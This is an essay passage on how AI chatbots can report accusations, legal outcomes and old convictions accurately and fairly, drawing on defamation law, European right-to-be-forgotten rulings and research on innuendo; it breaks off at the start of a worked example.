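A model should start by separating what the user asks from what the user assumes. If a user asks "What did X do to those homeowners?", the model should check whether anyone has accused X of mistreating homeowners, and if so, who. It should first search for X's full name, trade and town, and add the alleged offence only in a later search, because starting with "X fraud" will mostly turn up pages about fraud, whether or not they concern X.

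The check should depend on documents, because it isn't enough for the model to ask itself whether the user's assumption is true. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tried this with real questions from Reddit, and one small model gave sound assumptions an average score of 0.93 and false ones 0.84, too small a difference to rely on. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes how clumsy checking can also make a model worse at answering ordinary questions. A model that habitually disputed accusations would end up disputing X's real conviction for falsifying safety records.

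The best documents are court records and reports from established news outlets. For a private person, the model should usually start with news reports, but it can reasonably look up a particular case if the user mentions one.

The model then has to open the page and find the sentence that supports the accusation. That sentence and the text around it should identify X, describe the accusation and make clear who made it. If the page won't open, the model can't cite it as proof. If the page attributes the story to another outlet, the model should look for the original report, because many articles can repeat the same mistake. If the site is unfamiliar, the model needs a second, independent source.

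If all of this turns up only an anonymous post or a dead link, the model should leave the accusation out and tell the user that it found no reliable report. It should not substitute something similar, such as a lawsuit against another builder in the same town.

### "I found no record of this" and "this did not happen"

"I found no record of this" is a statement about a search, and "this did not happen" is a statement about the world. How far the first supports the second depends on how likely the search was to find a real accusation. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that a prosecutor charged the person, and *m* the probability that the search would miss a real charge. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there was a charge is

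$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a model searches for a criminal charge against a senator and for one against a builder, and the probability *p* that the charge exists is 50% in each case before the search. Newspapers would almost certainly report a charge against a senator, so the probability *m* that the search misses a real charge might be 2%. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a charge falls to about 2%. The local paper may have ignored a charge against a builder, or its archive may be offline, so *m* might be 40%, and an empty search lowers the probability only to about 29%. The model could reasonably say "There is no such charge" about the senator, but it would be reckless to say so about the builder.

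Searches miss a lot of local news. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 38.8% of the chatbots' errors to a failure to find relevant material, and these failures clustered around local details and little-known people and organisations. Publishers can also block AI companies, as the BBC does. Three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC, even though every question came from its reporting.

The model should therefore say what was searched. In *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025), Idaho authorities reported that a national check of adult records had found no criminal record for Roley, who died at the scene. He was 20, so the check covered only about two years of his life, and local authorities had also had minor dealings with him. A model could justifiably say that he had no adult criminal record, but not that he had never been in trouble with the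 police.

A model can say "this did not happen" when it has evidence against the accusation, not merely a lack of evidence for it. Gemma's story about Blackburn relied on a campaign that took place 11 years later than the story claimed, and its links did not support it. In Mallinson's case, police arrested somebody else, and reporters traced the false claim to an impersonator. The model should also report any denial from the accused, though this is weaker evidence because guilty people also deny things.

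False denials do harm too. CBS found a dozen instances in which Grok said that Kirk was alive the day after his death, and Perplexity's bot on X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario". If one search finds nothing and a model then tells a homeowner that someone with a conviction has never faced charges, it misleads the homeowner as much as if it had found the conviction and left it out.

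Vague wording can also be unfair to X. "There is no confirmed evidence that X is an arsonist" suggests that unconfirmed evidence exists. "I searched news reports and found no one accusing X of arson" is better, if the model did search. If it is answering from training alone, it should say "I don't know of any such accusation, but I haven't searched." It can then offer to search, or tell the homeowner which local court would hold the records.

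## Step 3: state exactly what was alleged, found or admitted

Once a model has confirmed that somebody accused a person of wrongdoing, it has to state what the accusation was and how the case ended. Court records usually give both in a few words, which are easy to lose in a paraphrase.

### What each legal status establishes

The wordings in this table describe imaginary cases against X, the contractor.

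| Legal status | What it establishes | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | An authority looked into a suspicion. It may have found nothing. | "Police said in May 2014 that they were investigating X's safety records." |
| Arrested | Police suspected X and took X into custody. | "Police arrested X in May 2014. I found no report of a charge." |
| Charged | Prosecutors formally accused X. No court has decided whether X did it. | "Prosecutors charged X with fraud in June 2014. X denies it." |
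| Convicted | A criminal court determined that X was guilty of that offence, and no other. | "A jury convicted X of falsifying safety records." |
| Under appeal | X has asked a higher court to change the result. | "A jury convicted X. X has appealed, and the higher court had not ruled as of March 2015." |
| Overturned | The conviction no longer stands, because of a legal error or new evidence. X may face another trial. | "An appeal court overturned X's conviction in 2016, and prosecutors did not retry X." |
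| Acquitted | The prosecution failed to prove the charge, and the law treats X as not guilty. | "A jury acquitted X of fraud." |
| Charges dropped | Prosecutors ended the case before a verdict. They can sometimes bring it again. | "Prosecutors charged X with fraud but dropped the charge four months later." |
| Pardoned | An official such as a president or governor forgave the offence. This does not usually mean that X was innocent. | "A jury convicted X in 2014, and the governor pardoned X in 2020." |
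| Found liable in a civil case | A court held X responsible for a wrong, usually because it was more likely than not. This is not a conviction. | "A civil jury found X liable for fraud and ordered X to pay $40,000." |
| Settled without admission | The two sides ended the case. X admitted nothing, and no court decided the claims they settled. | "A customer sued X for fraud. They settled, and X did not admit wrongdoing." |

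One case can include charges with different outcomes. "A jury found X guilty at a fraud trial" is literally true of X's 2014 trial, but most readers would conclude that X committed fraud. The model should give the outcome of each charge separately.

Some of these terms do not translate well. In France, an investigating judge can place a suspect under *mise en examen*, which English-language newspapers often translate as "charged". "Under formal investigation" is closer, because the judge may later close the case without sending it to trial. In the US and Britain, a conviction stands during an appeal, but Italy's constitution treats defendants as not guilty until the judgment is final, so a model should describe an Italian conviction under appeal as "not final".

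A person can be convicted without admitting guilt, as when an American defendant pleads no contest. Someone who accepts a police caution in England admits the offence but has no conviction. For centuries, Scottish juries could also acquit with the verdict "not proven", which the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish in 2025. A model should keep the local term and explain it rather than substitute the nearest American one.

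### Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X

Sergii Grybniak founded Opporty, a company with an online marketplace for small businesses. In January 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sued him and the company. The SEC alleged that they had raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors by selling unregistered crypto tokens (SEC, *Sergii “Sergey” Grybniak and Opporty International, Inc*, 2025). It also alleged that they had misled buyers, for example by exaggerating how many users the marketplace had and claiming that the offering was "100% SEC compliant".

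In September 2024 a federal court in New York found that Grybniak and Opporty had broken the registration rules. It did not decide the fraud claims because the two sides genuinely disputed the facts. They then settled, and on February 4, 2025 the court entered a final judgment that Grybniak had accepted without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. The judgment imposed a $100,000 penalty and barred him for three years from taking part in securities offerings, except to trade for his own account.

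Grybniak later sued Google and the social network X over answers from their AI tools. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on Eugene Volokh's law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the alleged outputs. One stated that Grybniak was "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations and engaging in deceptive conduct", although no court had found this. Another, from Grok, allegedly cited the SEC and a federal court ruling for the claim that he had committed securities fraud. According to the post, the reference to the SEC was accurate but the reference to the court was apparently wrong.

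Grybniak also alleges that the statements continued after he told both companies about them. Neither suit appears to have had a ruling as of early December 2026, so his account of what the AI tools told users is also still an allegation.

#### Rewriting the answer

Taken clause by clause, the alleged Grok answer needs these changes:

| Words in the alleged answer | What the record supports |
|---|---|
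| "Yes, according to the … SEC" | The SEC alleged fraud in a civil lawsuit. "Yes" has to go, because it presents the allegation as the answer. |
| "and a federal court ruling" | The court ruled against Grybniak on registration only. |
| "committed securities fraud" | No court decided this, and he did not admit it. |
| "and related violations" | The violation the court found was selling unregistered securities, so the answer should name it. |
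| (nothing about the outcome) | He accepted a final judgment in February 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. |

A corrected answer could read:

> The SEC filed a civil suit against Sergii Grybniak in 2020, alleging that he and his company sold crypto tokens fraudulently and without registering them. In 2024 a federal court found that they had broken the registration rules, but it did not decide the fraud claims. In 2025 he accepted a final judgment without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgment included a $100,000 penalty and orders not to violate the registration rules or two antifraud provisions.

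If there is only room for one sentence, it should include the registration finding, because omitting it would whitewash Grybniak. The sentence should also mention the fraud claim and say that it is undecided, since leaving out the word "undecided" could defame him.

His own account also needs care. He says the judgment rests only on a registration rule and two provisions that concern negligence, not fraud. The SEC can prove a violation of those two provisions, sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, without showing intent to deceive. But lawyers commonly call all of section 17(a) an antifraud provision, and 17(a)(3) covers conduct that "would operate as a fraud or deceit" on a buyer. Naming the provisions, or saying that they don't require intent, is therefore safer than adopting either side's label.

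#### How accurate sources can mislead

A model could misstate what was alleged or found without inventing anything. When the SEC (2020) announced the lawsuit, it wrote that it had "charged" Grybniak's company and its founder. The SEC regularly uses that word for civil suits and cannot bring criminal charges, but a model might not know that the word means something different here. The headline of the 2025 release mentions a final judgment for an "Unregistered and Misleading ICO" (initial coin offering), although the court had found only that the offering was unregistered.

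The most misleading words are in the judgment itself, which contains the phrase "the allegations in the complaint are true and admitted by Defendants". The sentence begins by limiting this to one purpose, which is to stop Grybniak from using bankruptcy to escape the penalty. The same language appears in other SEC judgments. A model that searches a court file for the word "admitted" and quotes only that phrase would be quoting a genuine source accurately, but would wrongly conclude that Grybniak had confessed.

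From 1972, the SEC would settle only if the defendant agreed not to deny its allegations publicly, so a defendant's silence could be misleading. Goodwin's *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* (2026) explains that the SEC did not want people to think it had imposed a penalty for something that never happened. The SEC dropped the requirement on May 18, 2026. According to Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026), it also won't enforce earlier defendants' promises not to deny allegations, though it can still settle cases without an admission.

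So a model should not treat the lack of a denial in an older SEC settlement as a sign of guilt. It should also search for new denials, because people who settled years ago are now free to make them.

### Summaries that drop the qualifiers

Volokh points out that these suits differ from most earlier ones, which concerned made-up facts or mixed-up identities. Grybniak alleges that AI tools overstated the contents of real documents, which is a common claim against newspapers.

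Models tend to overstate what they summarise. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts, such as "the treatment is effective" where the researchers had written that it was effective in the patients they studied. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, drew broader conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking a model to be accurate tended to make the problem worse.

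Those models are now old, and the texts were not about crime. But "in the patients they studied" and "the SEC alleged" both limit a claim, and a summary is likely to drop such phrases while keeping the rest of the claim, because they seem to add little.

The second model that checks a person's role could also check for this. For each statement about wrongdoing, it could extract who made the claim, what they claimed, which legal step the claim belonged to and how that step ended, first from the source and then from the draft. Any difference needs fixing, for example if the source attributes a fraud claim to the SEC but the draft attributes it to a court.

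### Why "allegedly" is not enough

The law rightly requires a model to do more than put "allegedly" before every accusation.

#### Repeating an accusation

A blogger who repeats two former employees' claim that X bribes building inspectors can be as liable as they are. In England, a publisher who defends such a report as true has to prove the substance of the accusation, not merely that the employees made it. Otherwise anyone could avoid liability for spreading a rumour by attributing it to someone else.

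English courts distinguish three levels of accusation, following the 2002 case *Chase v News Group Newspapers*. A statement can mean that X is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect X, or only that there are grounds to investigate. Wording can change the level, so "police are investigating X" is usually less serious than "X is a suspect". Even the lowest level needs real grounds, and other people's suspicion of X is not generally enough.

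Presenting an accusation as an opinion does not help much either. In 1990 the US Supreme Court said that "in my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because it implies that the speaker knows facts that support it.

#### Reports of official proceedings

The main exception is the fair-report privilege, which protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings even if the accusation is false. Without it, newspapers could hardly cover trials. English law gives its strongest protection to reports of public court hearings published at the time of the proceedings. American states differ, particularly on whether the privilege covers a lawsuit that no judge has acted on yet. Many require the report to make clear that its information comes from an official source.

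An AI company could presumably claim this privilege too. It protects sentences like "The SEC alleged in a 2020 lawsuit that Grybniak ran a fraudulent offering", but not "A federal court found that he committed fraud", which misreports the proceeding. Precise attribution is therefore much better than "allegedly", which leaves out who made the allegation, where, and whether a court has since rejected it.

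"Allegedly" can also be too weak. If a jury rejected the claim that X defrauded customers but found that X falsified safety records, the sentence "X allegedly defrauded customers and falsified safety records" treats both claims as unproven. This is unfair to X about the fraud and to X's customers about the records.

#### True sentences with a false implication

A description can also defame someone without containing a false sentence. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a Tennessee newspaper had reported that a woman went to another woman's home, found her husband there with the other woman, and shot her. Readers would assume an affair, but the article left out that the other woman's husband and two neighbours were also in the house. Tennessee's Supreme Court held that the newspaper could not defend itself by showing that each sentence was true if the overall impression was false.

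Models combine facts from different pages, so they can easily imply an accusation by accident. Most readers would see the suggestion of a bribe in "X won the school contract in May. In June the building inspector bought a boat." Neither sentence accuses anyone, so checking each one separately would not catch the problem. The model should ask what an ordinary reader would conclude from the whole paragraph, and whether any source supports that conclusion.

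### How readers take hints and denials

Experiments suggest that readers do draw these conclusions. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner and colleagues (1981) showed people headlines about unfamiliar individuals. Some headlines made an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some turned it into a question, some denied it, and some were neutral. The questions damaged people's impressions of the person as much, or nearly as much, as the accusations did, and even the denials did some damage. Doubts about the newspaper's credibility weakened the effect of the accusations more than that of the innuendo.

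In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) propose that observers who hear a leading question infer that the questioner has evidence, because people normally have a reason for asking what they ask. A heading such as "Did X defraud homeowners?" would probably have this effect on readers of an AI summary, even if the summary cleared X.

More recently, Lyons, Merola and Reifler tested conspiracy theories instead of crimes, in an experiment with about 1,000 people. *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018) reports that implication alone significantly increased belief in false facts. A later report of the University of Exeter's research, *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018), adds that news outlets can unwittingly spread such theories by quoting people who question an institution's motives.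 A model could do the same by quoting an angry customer's speculation about X.

Denials work better when they explain what happened. In survey experiments from 2012 and 2013, Nyhan and Reifler randomly assigned people to read one of four versions of news dispatches about the sudden resignation of Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator. One version contained no innuendo, and another hinted at misconduct. The other two followed the hint with either a strongly supported denial or a different reason for the resignation. The different reason reduced suspicion significantly more than the denial did. In their report on corrections, they therefore advise people to state what is correct instead of only denying what is false.

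This is another reason for a correction about Ashley MacIsaac to mention that he was confused with another man. "MacIsaac is not a sex offender" is true, but on its own it leaves readers wondering why anyone would need to say it.

Denying an accusation that the user has never heard can backfire. In 1992 Gruenfeld and Wyer found that newspaper denials increased people's belief in claims they already thought were false, perhaps because people wondered why a newspaper would bother to deny them. *Newspaper Headlines and the Boomerang Effect* revisited this by asking people to rate the plausibility of 24 statements before and after the statements were attributed to a newspaper. It again found effects linked to how informative the statements were. If a user only asks where X's office is, a model should not volunteer that nobody has accused X of arson.

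None of these studies used chatbots, and several are decades old. They are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in an AI answer today. But acting on their findings has little downside. The model should put the outcome before the accusation ("A jury acquitted X of fraud in 2014") and give the reason for the outcome if a source reports one.

### When the case has moved on

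A model answering from training alone has no information about events after its training data ends. If prosecutors charged X in June and the data ended in July, the model will still give the once-correct answer that X is awaiting trial long after the jury's verdict.

These errors build up quickly. If half of all pending cases of some kind end within *h* months, and cases end at a steady rate, the share that have ended after *t* months is

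$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Suppose *h*, the time it takes for half of the people awaiting trial to leave that status, is eight months, and the model's data ended 16 months ago. Then three-quarters of the people it describes as awaiting trial no longer are.

Old reports can also outnumber the latest one. Italy's highest court definitively acquitted Amanda Knox of murder in March 2015. Before that, a court convicted her in 2009, an appeal court acquitted her in 2011, the highest court annulled that acquittal in 2013, and another court convicted her again in 2014. A model that relied on articles from any one of those years could give a confident, well-sourced but outdated answer. "Acquitted" alone is also incomplete, because in January 2025 the highest court upheld her separate conviction for falsely accusing a bar owner of the murder.

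Web access helps only if the model finds the newest information and uses it. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20% of them. ChatGPT still described Francis as the current pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. An assistant that misses such widely reported news can also miss the outcome of a local builder's trial.

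#### When to search again

A model with web access should search before it describes any living person's criminal or civil case, even one it seems to remember well. This matters most for investigations, charges and appeals, which are expected to lead to a further decision. But final outcomes can also change, through pardons and overturned convictions.

The model should search for the outcome of the case as well as the accusation. Searching for "X fraud charge" will mostly return reports from the day of the charge, so the model should also try "acquitted", "dismissed", "sentenced" and "appeal", and check the court's own record if it has the case number. An article's latest update may be at the bottom, under the original headline.

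If a user returns to a conversation a week later and asks the model to turn its answer into an email, the model should search again so that it doesn't present old information as current. The same applies to an AI Overview that Google has stored and shows to later users. In Europe, a search engine may have a legal duty to make its results reflect the current position in a case.

#### How to date a statement

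A model should describe each legal step in the past tense and give its date, because a sentence like "X is facing fraud charges" becomes false as soon as the case ends. "Prosecutors charged X with fraud in June 2014" would then be incomplete but still true.

The model should also date the status of a case by its latest source, not by the day it answers. If the newest report is from August 2014, "As of December 2026, X is awaiting trial" is wrong even if the model searched that morning. It should write "In August 2014 X was awaiting trial. I found no later report, so I don't know how the case ended."

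After twelve years, the case has almost certainly ended, and the model should tell the homeowner that. It can suggest asking the court or X for the result. If X is a private person and the user didn't ask about legal trouble, the model should usually leave out an old charge with no known outcome.

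## Step 4: decide whether an old conviction still belongs

In 1994 a Belgian doctor who had been drinking caused a car crash that killed two people and injured three others. The daily newspaper *Le Soir* named him in an article of about twenty lines. A court convicted him in 2000 and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence, and in 2006 he obtained a rehabilitation order. *Le Soir* put its archive online in 2008, and by 2012 the article was the first Google result for his name.

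Judges who later dealt with his case called him G. Suppose a new patient asks a chatbot who G. is. The model has identified the right man and can state his crime and sentence correctly, but it still has to decide whether to mention a crash from 32 years ago.

### The case for and against mentioning it

The best argument for mentioning the crash is that two people died. Their families can't ask anyone to forget it, and an answer that describes G. only as an experienced doctor leaves them out. Patients may also feel that a doctor's drinking concerns them. Courts try people in public partly so that everyone can see how the state uses its power, and that is harder to see if records disappear whenever they embarrass someone.

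On the other side, a judge set G.'s punishment and he completed it. A chatbot that tells every patient about the crash adds a second, endless punishment that no judge chose. G. told the newspaper's owners that he feared dismissal or the loss of his patients. People who can't find work because of an old conviction are probably more likely to offend again, so letting them start afresh also protects the public. The 1994 crash is also weak evidence of how G. treats patients today.

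Most of the arguments for mentioning the crash only justify keeping a record of it. Historians and road-safety researchers need the article to exist, but not to appear whenever somebody looks up a doctor. Public safety is the exception, because a warning is useless unless it reaches the person at risk. But it only justifies mentioning the crash if the old crime indicates a danger today.

### What European judges have decided

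European law makes a similar distinction. The right to be forgotten, which exists chiefly in Europe, is a person's legal claim to have certain information about them erased or made harder to find. Judges have mostly made information harder to find rather than erasing it.

The leading case is *Google Spain*, from 2014. Searches for a Spanish man's name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of property to recover his debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, let the newspaper keep the notices online but held that Google had to stop linking to them in searches for his name. Lawyers call this delisting. Google can still show a delisted page in response to other searches, according to *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), the High Court of Justice's official summary of a later English case. By October 2017, people had asked Google to delist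 almost 1.9 million links.

#### Criminal records and Article 10

The Spanish notices were about debts. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets a stricter rule for criminal records. An organisation may process data about convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing and displaying it. Only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of convictions.

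Read literally, the restriction on criminal data could stop Google from linking to most court reports. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union avoided that result by applying the restriction to a search engine only once somebody asks it to remove a particular link. The court also held that reports of a prosecution count as criminal data, as do reports of a conviction.

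When someone asks Google to remove a link to a page that describes an earlier stage of a case and is now out of date, Google has to weigh the person's rights against the interests of people searching. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the factors, including the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time that has passed, and the person's public role and past conduct. Even if Google is allowed to keep the link, it must rearrange the results so that pages about the current legal position come first, according to *(1) GC (2) AF (3) BH (4) ED v CNIL*, a case note from the London barristers' chambers 5RB.

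#### Pages that are provably wrong

In *TU and RE v Google*, two managers of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles criticising their investment model, which they said were inaccurate. Google replied that it did not know whether they were. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), a person who requests delisting has to show that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. They only have to provide evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need to have won a case against the publisher first. If that evidence is good enough, Google must delist the page, but it doesn't have to investigate for itself. If the error is not obvious, Google can keep the link until a regulator or court decides otherwise, but it must warn users about any proceedings it has been told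 of.

The managers had also complained about thumbnail photos of them in Google's image results. The judges held that Google had to weigh the photos separately from the articles, because the results showed them without their original context. A chatbot removes context in much the same way when it mentions a conviction in half a sentence.

#### G.'s case

G. sued the publisher of *Le Soir*, Patrick Hurbain, and the Belgian courts ordered Hurbain to replace G.'s name with a letter in the online article. Hurbain complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that the order violated his freedom of expression. He lost in July 2023 by 12 votes to 5 (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Hurbain v Belgium*).

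The majority began from a principle that favoured Hurbain. Newspaper archives should generally remain "authentic, reliable and complete", and anyone who wants to change one has to show that it is doing them serious harm. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) then sets out seven criteria for such requests:

| Criterion | G.'s case |
|---|---|
| Nature of the information | A fatal crash that led to a conviction. It was serious, but not so serious that time made no difference. |
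| Time elapsed | Nearly 16 years between the article and G.'s first request |
| Present interest | None in who the driver was. The article added only a statistic to the debate on road safety. |
| How well known the person is, and their conduct since | G. was not a public figure and had served his sentence. |
| Harm from keeping it online | It gave G. what the Belgian judges called a "virtual criminal record". |
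| How easy it is to find | Free to read, and high in the results for his name |
| Effect on press freedom | Limited. Only the name in the online version changed, and the paper archive stayed intact. |

A worse crime can lead to the opposite result. In 2018 the same court let German media keep the names of two people convicted of murdering a well-known actor. The public was still interested in the case, and the two had approached the press after their conviction to try to get the case reopened.

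### Two businessmen, one winner

England has a more mechanical rule about old convictions. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become spent after a set time, meaning the law disregards them for most purposes. The time runs from the end of the sentence and depends on the sentence's length, not on the type of offence. In 2018 it was two years for a six-month prison sentence and seven years for a four-year one, and convictions with sentences over four years never became spent. Parliament has since shortened these periods, and since October 2023 some convictions with longer sentences can also become spent.

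In 2018 two businessmen with spent convictions asked the High Court in London to make Google delist reports of their crimes. The judge called them NT1 and NT2 because naming them in a public judgment would have publicised their crimes again. He ruled against NT1 and in favour of NT2 (Warby, 2018, *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC*).

NT1 had been involved in a property business that dealt with the public, and a court convicted him in the late 1990s of conspiring to falsify accounts. NT2 was an executive at a company whose environmental practices had attracted protests, some criminal interference and death threats against him. He hired investigators to find out who was responsible and approved their plan to tap phones and hack computers. These facts separated the two men:

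| | NT1 (lost) | NT2 (won) |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Dishonesty in business | Invasion of privacy |
| Plea | Convicted after a trial | Pleaded guilty |
| Sentence | Four years, then the longest that could become spent | Six months, which was always going to become spent |
| Attitude | Did not accept his guilt | Showed genuine remorse |
| Public statements since | Blog and social media posts that misrepresented his past and his integrity | Interviews in which he discussed the conviction, and no false claims |
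| As a witness | Unreliable and sometimes dishonest | Honest and generally reliable |
| Current work | Still in business, handling large sums | A different field, where the conviction had little or no relevance |
| Children | Adults | Some still at school |

Warby found the matter more finely balanced than the lawyers on both sides had suggested when they called their arguments "overwhelming". He held that a spent conviction is normally a weighty but not decisive reason against disclosing the crime. NT2 also won on a separate point, because one newspaper item wrongly suggested that he had profited from his crime and hidden the money. Neither man received damages.

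A model that searched for NT1's name might have found his posts and repeated their claim that he was a man of integrity. Warby thought the old reports served a legitimate purpose in correcting that claim. So an old conviction can become relevant again because of what else is in the answer. If a model would otherwise repeat somebody's false account of their own career, it should either leave out the false claims or mention the conviction.

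A model can't copy all of Warby's reasoning. He reached his conclusions after a trial lasting several days, in which he watched both men answer questions, and nobody can judge remorse from a search result. But the offence, the plea, the sentence and the person's current business are often published, and those facts would probably have been enough to distinguish NT1 from NT2.

Someone with a spent conviction can't win an English libel case over an accurate report of it unless the publisher acted with malice, which here means a bad motive such as spite. Warby counted this against NT1, whose complaint was largely about his reputation.

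### Why the answer differs in the United States

In 2010 police in Connecticut arrested a woman on drug charges. The prosecutor dropped the case the next year, and under state law the official records were erased and she legally counted as never having been arrested. She sued newspaper publishers for defamation, arguing that their reports of the arrest had therefore become false.

A federal appeals court rejected this in *Martin v. Hearst* in 2015. The judges wrote that the statute "does not and cannot undo historical facts", according to Goldman's *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet*. They also rejected her argument that reporting the arrest without the outcome was misleading. According to Justia's *Martin v. Hearst Corp* (2015), they found that such a report may be incomplete but implies nothing false about her.

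The first part of the ruling is surely right as a matter of defamation law, since the arrest did happen. The second part is less convincing because the judges assumed that reasonable readers know that prosecutors drop some charges, but the headline experiments suggest that many would still think worse of her. A model that reports arrests and never mentions that prosecutors dropped the charges would be a bad model, even if a developer could lawfully build it under this ruling.

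Goldman points out that the ruling's logic also protects search engines, so an American in her position can't force Google to delist the reports. He thinks the right to be forgotten is misguided. He argues that if prosecutors keep dropping cases, police may be making bad arrests, and if the reports vanish, nobody can find out. But a researcher can count dropped cases without a chatbot telling a woman's neighbours about hers. His stronger objection is that European law lets a newspaper publish what a search engine may not link to. Defenders of the law reply that almost nobody reads a 1994 newspaper until a search for a name brings it up.

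### Newspapers that review their own archives

Some American newspapers now do voluntarily what the Belgian courts ordered *Le Soir* to do. In 2018, Cleveland.com began considering requests to remove names from old stories about minor crimes. The Boston Globe followed in 2021 with Fresh Start, under which a committee of journalists can update a story, remove a name or hide the page from search engines. Both are much less willing to do this for serious crimes or for people in public office.

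A model should respect these decisions, because an editor has reviewed the particular case. If the live article no longer names somebody, the model should not supply the name from an older copy or from its training. Erasing the name from a trained model is a much harder problem. These programmes mostly help people who know about them and are willing to ask, but a developer can apply the same standard to everybody, including people who don't know a chatbot is discussing them.

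### Search engine, archive or new biography?

None of these rulings concerned a chatbot, but European privacy law can apply to one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR may cover the model itself as well as its answers. How the rulings apply to a chatbot depends on what its answer most resembles.

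If a chatbot's answer is like a page of search results, the company need not do anything about an old conviction until the person asks for it to be left out of answers about their name. The company then has to weigh the request. The comparison has merit, because the user enters a name and gets back a profile. The European Court of Human Rights noted that search engines make it easier to build such profiles, and that their duties to the person may therefore differ from a newspaper's. But people can't see what a chatbot tells strangers about them, whereas they can look up their own Google results and decide which links to complain about.

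A chatbot with web access could also undo a delisting by accident. Google removes the link only from searches for the person's name. If the model searches for a doctor's home town and "fatal crash", the article may still come up, and the model will connect it with the doctor again.

A newspaper archive has much more freedom to leave old reports as they are, but it is the weakest of the comparisons. An archive preserves what a newspaper printed on a certain day, and removing a name damages that record. A chatbot writes a new text for each user, and if it leaves out G.'s crash, the article is still in the archive.

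If the answer is a new biography, each mention of a conviction is a fresh disclosure. Long before the first lawsuits against search engines, European judges held in press cases that people who have left prison have an interest in no longer being confronted with their crimes. The judges gave great weight to the time between the conviction, the release and the new publication. On this view, the company has to justify mentioning the conviction every time, even if nobody has complained. Article 10 might also apply in full. Newspapers have exemptions for journalism, but Warby held that Google could not use the English one for its search results, and an AI company would probably struggle to use it too.

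A biography is the best comparison for an answer written in prose. The Munich judges reasoned similarly about AI Overviews, although their case concerned false claims rather than old convictions. The links under an AI answer are still search results, so the delisting rules suit them well.

But a chatbot has an advantage over a biographer, who writes one book for every reader. It often knows why the user is asking.

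### A decision list

A model that has found a real, correctly reported conviction can ask six questions about it.

1. **Is it relevant to the question?** A fraud conviction matters to somebody about to invest money with the person, and hardly at all to somebody who wants to know when their shop opens.
2. **How old is it?** The model should count from the end of the sentence, and check whether the country that convicted the person now treats the conviction as spent, sealed or erased.
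3. **How serious was it?** The length of the sentence is a rough guide. A murder stays relevant far longer than a theft from a shop.
4. **Does the person have a public role now?** Voters have a claim to know about a candidate's past that neighbours don't have about a retired clerk's.
5. **Did it happen again?** A second, similar conviction makes the first more relevant, because it suggests a pattern.
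6. **What has the person said about it?** Somebody who describes the crime in a current memoir, as James Keene did, can hardly object to an accurate sentence about it. Somebody who spoke about it once and has since stopped, like NT2, has a better case for being left alone. A false denial counts in favour of mentioning it.

The model should consider relevance first because that alone can settle many cases. If the conviction clearly bears on what the user is deciding, the model should normally mention it, unless it is both old and minor. If it isn't relevant, the model should leave it out unless the person has a public role or the crime was exceptionally serious. When these factors conflict and the person is private, leaving the conviction out is safer because the user can still ask a more specific question.

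In G.'s case, the model should therefore leave out the crash when a patient asks who he is. If the patient has already heard about the crash and asks what happened, the model should give the conviction, the sentence and the rehabilitation order.

#### X, the contractor

A homeowner who is thinking of hiring X asks the model about X. X's only conviction, for falsifying safety records, is twelve years old. But it concerns the safety of buildings, which X still works on, and the homeowner could be hurt if X falsified records again, so the model should mention the conviction. The model should probably do so even if the user only asks "Who is X?", because most people who look up a contractor are thinking of hiring one. If X had retired, the model should leave the conviction out of its answer to "Who is X?"

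#### Ruth, the piano teacher

In 1992, at 20, Ruth received a suspended sentence for selling cannabis to other students. She is now 54, teaches the piano, and has not been in the news since. If a neighbour asks who she is, the model should say she teaches the piano.

The model's task is harder if a parent asks whether Ruth has a criminal record. "No" would be a lie. "I can't discuss that" would reveal almost as much as "yes" if the model says it only about people who have a record. The model needs an answer that is true of both Ruth and a teacher with no convictions: "I found no reports of recent or serious offences. I don't report old, minor convictions of private people, so this is not a full record check." It can then explain how to arrange an official check, where the law allows one.

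Under this approach, teachers with no convictions get a slightly less reassuring answer than they deserve, and some parents will think they should decide what counts as minor. But the alternative is that a sentence a judge suspended in 1992 comes up every time Ruth takes on a new pupil.

#### Owen, the candidate

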